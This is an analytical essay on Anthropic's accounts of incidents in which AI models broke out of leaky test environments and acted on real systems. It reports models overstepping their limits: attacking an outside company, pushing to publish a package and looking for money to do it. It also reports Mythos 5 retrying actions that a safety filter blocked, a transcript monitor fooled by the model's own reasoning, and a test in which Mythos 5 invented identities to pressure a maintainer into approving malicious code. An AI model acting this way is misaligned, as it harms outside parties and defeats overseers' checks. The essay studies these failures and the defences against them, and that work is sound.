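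Other faults combined with the open connection. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after cutting off its target, but another configuration mistake stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times. Perrow described such combinations of small failures, but these tests were not tightly coupled, because they ran for many hours and someone watching could have ended them.

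A simple change to the test might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic reran the research model with instructions that let it quit, without penalty, if a fault had made the task impossible. The model quit within four turns every time when the reruns began at the moment it discovered that its target was gone. It quit within ten turns only 40% of the time when they began later, while it was working out whether the internet was real.

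The control accounts also help explain why one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts after a run, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Like the train-door computer misled by a sliding wheel, the monitor had a false model of the process, in this case because it relied on information from the system it was supposed to check.

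But faulty controls do not explain why models behaved differently in the same position. When Anthropic put several models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and Opus 5 held back every time. That difference must come from the models. It does not show that Opus 5 is more cautious in general, because Opus 5 almost never held back at the equivalent point in the research model's run.

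### What persistence explains

The models' abilities were intact throughout the incidents. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions during its run, most of them attempts to publish the package. When one approach failed, it tried another, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed in order to register. This behavior fits the definition of a goal-pursuing system much better than that of a broken tool.

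An experiment with reminders suggests that the models' own activity added to this persistence. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to use only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

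The errors were also fairly consistent. When Anthropic replayed the period in which the research model was deciding whether the internet was real, it wrongly concluded 75% of the time that it was a simulation. Using the squared-error measure from the hot mess research, we can write the correct answer as (1, 0) and the model's average answer as (0.25, 0.75). The total error is then 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and

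bias² = 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125.

Variance makes up the remaining 0.375, so error-incoherence is only 25%. The hot mess theory predicts mostly scattered errors on a task this long and difficult. This result counts only slightly against the theory, because it comes from a single decision in one incident.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking during training partly caused the persistence. To test this, it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed environments. In a simulation, that version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did. This shows that reward hacking can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, and milder forms of it did not become more common as training went on.

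Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably contributed. It had trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other, which employees found much more usable. The released version did only slightly worse on safety tests, and the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

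Rasmussen's account of drift fits this decision closely, because the gain in usability was obvious and the loss of safety was hard to see. The organisational explanation and the one based on persistence are compatible, since an ordinary trade-off inside a company helped produce a model that was too persistent.

### Evidence against a hidden aim

Anthropic found no sign that the models in the four incidents concealed evidence of their actions, worked with other agents or pursued goals beyond the exercise. This is evidence against the idea that they were seeking power for later use. Mythos 5 looked for money, which was a small example of instrumental reasoning, but only to complete its task. Opus 4.6's repeated attempts to quit are also hard to reconcile with a general drive to keep operating.

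The incidents do not look like the work of a villainous character either. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, which a model that wanted to harm people would not have needed to do.

The research model's decision to stop is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In July, Anthropic took it as a hopeful sign that more advanced models might respond better. But when the company reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within 120 actions would be

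1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49.

On that assumption, the model would probably have stopped eventually. Anthropic warns that the chances may not be independent, in which case some runs might have continued indefinitely. But recognizing that the situation was real did affect whether the model stopped. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

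The finding of no concealment also applies only to these four incidents. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software project's maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. Anthropic's September assessment does not cover that case.

The incidents provide little evidence about whether AI agents resist correction, because nobody tried to stop the agents at the time. Anthropic did run a few tests in which a safety filter blocked the models' actions. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often persisted by trying a slightly different version of the blocked action, which the filter usually blocked too, but Anthropic saw no sophisticated attempt to defeat the filter.

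### Whether to limit agents or align them

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argues in GeekWire that developers should limit what an agent can access instead of trying to control its goals. Under this approach, which he calls "bounded autonomy", the agent chooses how to do its work, but software it cannot alter restricts which systems it can reach. This is close to the principle of least privilege that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

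Etzioni objects to relying on alignment because even a very well-behaved model will sometimes fail. If agents behave properly in 99.9% of a million daily tasks, there will still be a thousand violations a day. People can also remove a model's safety training. Limits on access have the further advantage that they do not depend on what a model believes. In the Anthropic incidents, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a bounded system would have actually withheld it.

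This is a good argument for making isolation the first defence, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the same arithmetic applies to isolation boundaries. People set them up under time pressure, and a boundary that holds in 99.9% of a million runs still fails a thousand times. The Anthropic incidents began with a boundary failure of this kind.

Anthropic therefore wants several layers of defence, including models that behave well when the other layers fail. It now asks its testing partners to check that a sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution and monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

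Extra layers could reduce the number of harmful runs. Suppose a boundary fails in one run in a thousand, and the model then does serious harm 82% of the time, as Mythos 5 did in the simulation. That would mean 82 harmful runs in every 100,000. If the model did serious harm only 33% of the time, there would be 33 harmful runs, and a monitor that independently caught nine in ten of those would leave about three.

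The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning was not independent in this sense, because the same false belief caused both the monitor and the model to fail. At least one monitor should therefore judge the model's actions without reading its explanation.

Etzioni's approach works best when an agent doesn't need the access that makes it dangerous. A payroll program, for example, doesn't need the open internet. But an agent that sends emails for a customer needs access to email, and limiting which systems it can reach won't prevent it from sending fraudulent messages. Etzioni concedes that limits have a drawback in testing too. The AI Security Institute and Lahav both argue that some tests of hacking ability may need controlled internet access to be realistic.

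In the test where Mythos 5 invented identities, the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so the model could reach the maintainer without any boundary failing. The institute said the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier. Etzioni takes this as a reason to build better barriers, and it is also a reason to want a model that would not have tried to deceive the maintainer.
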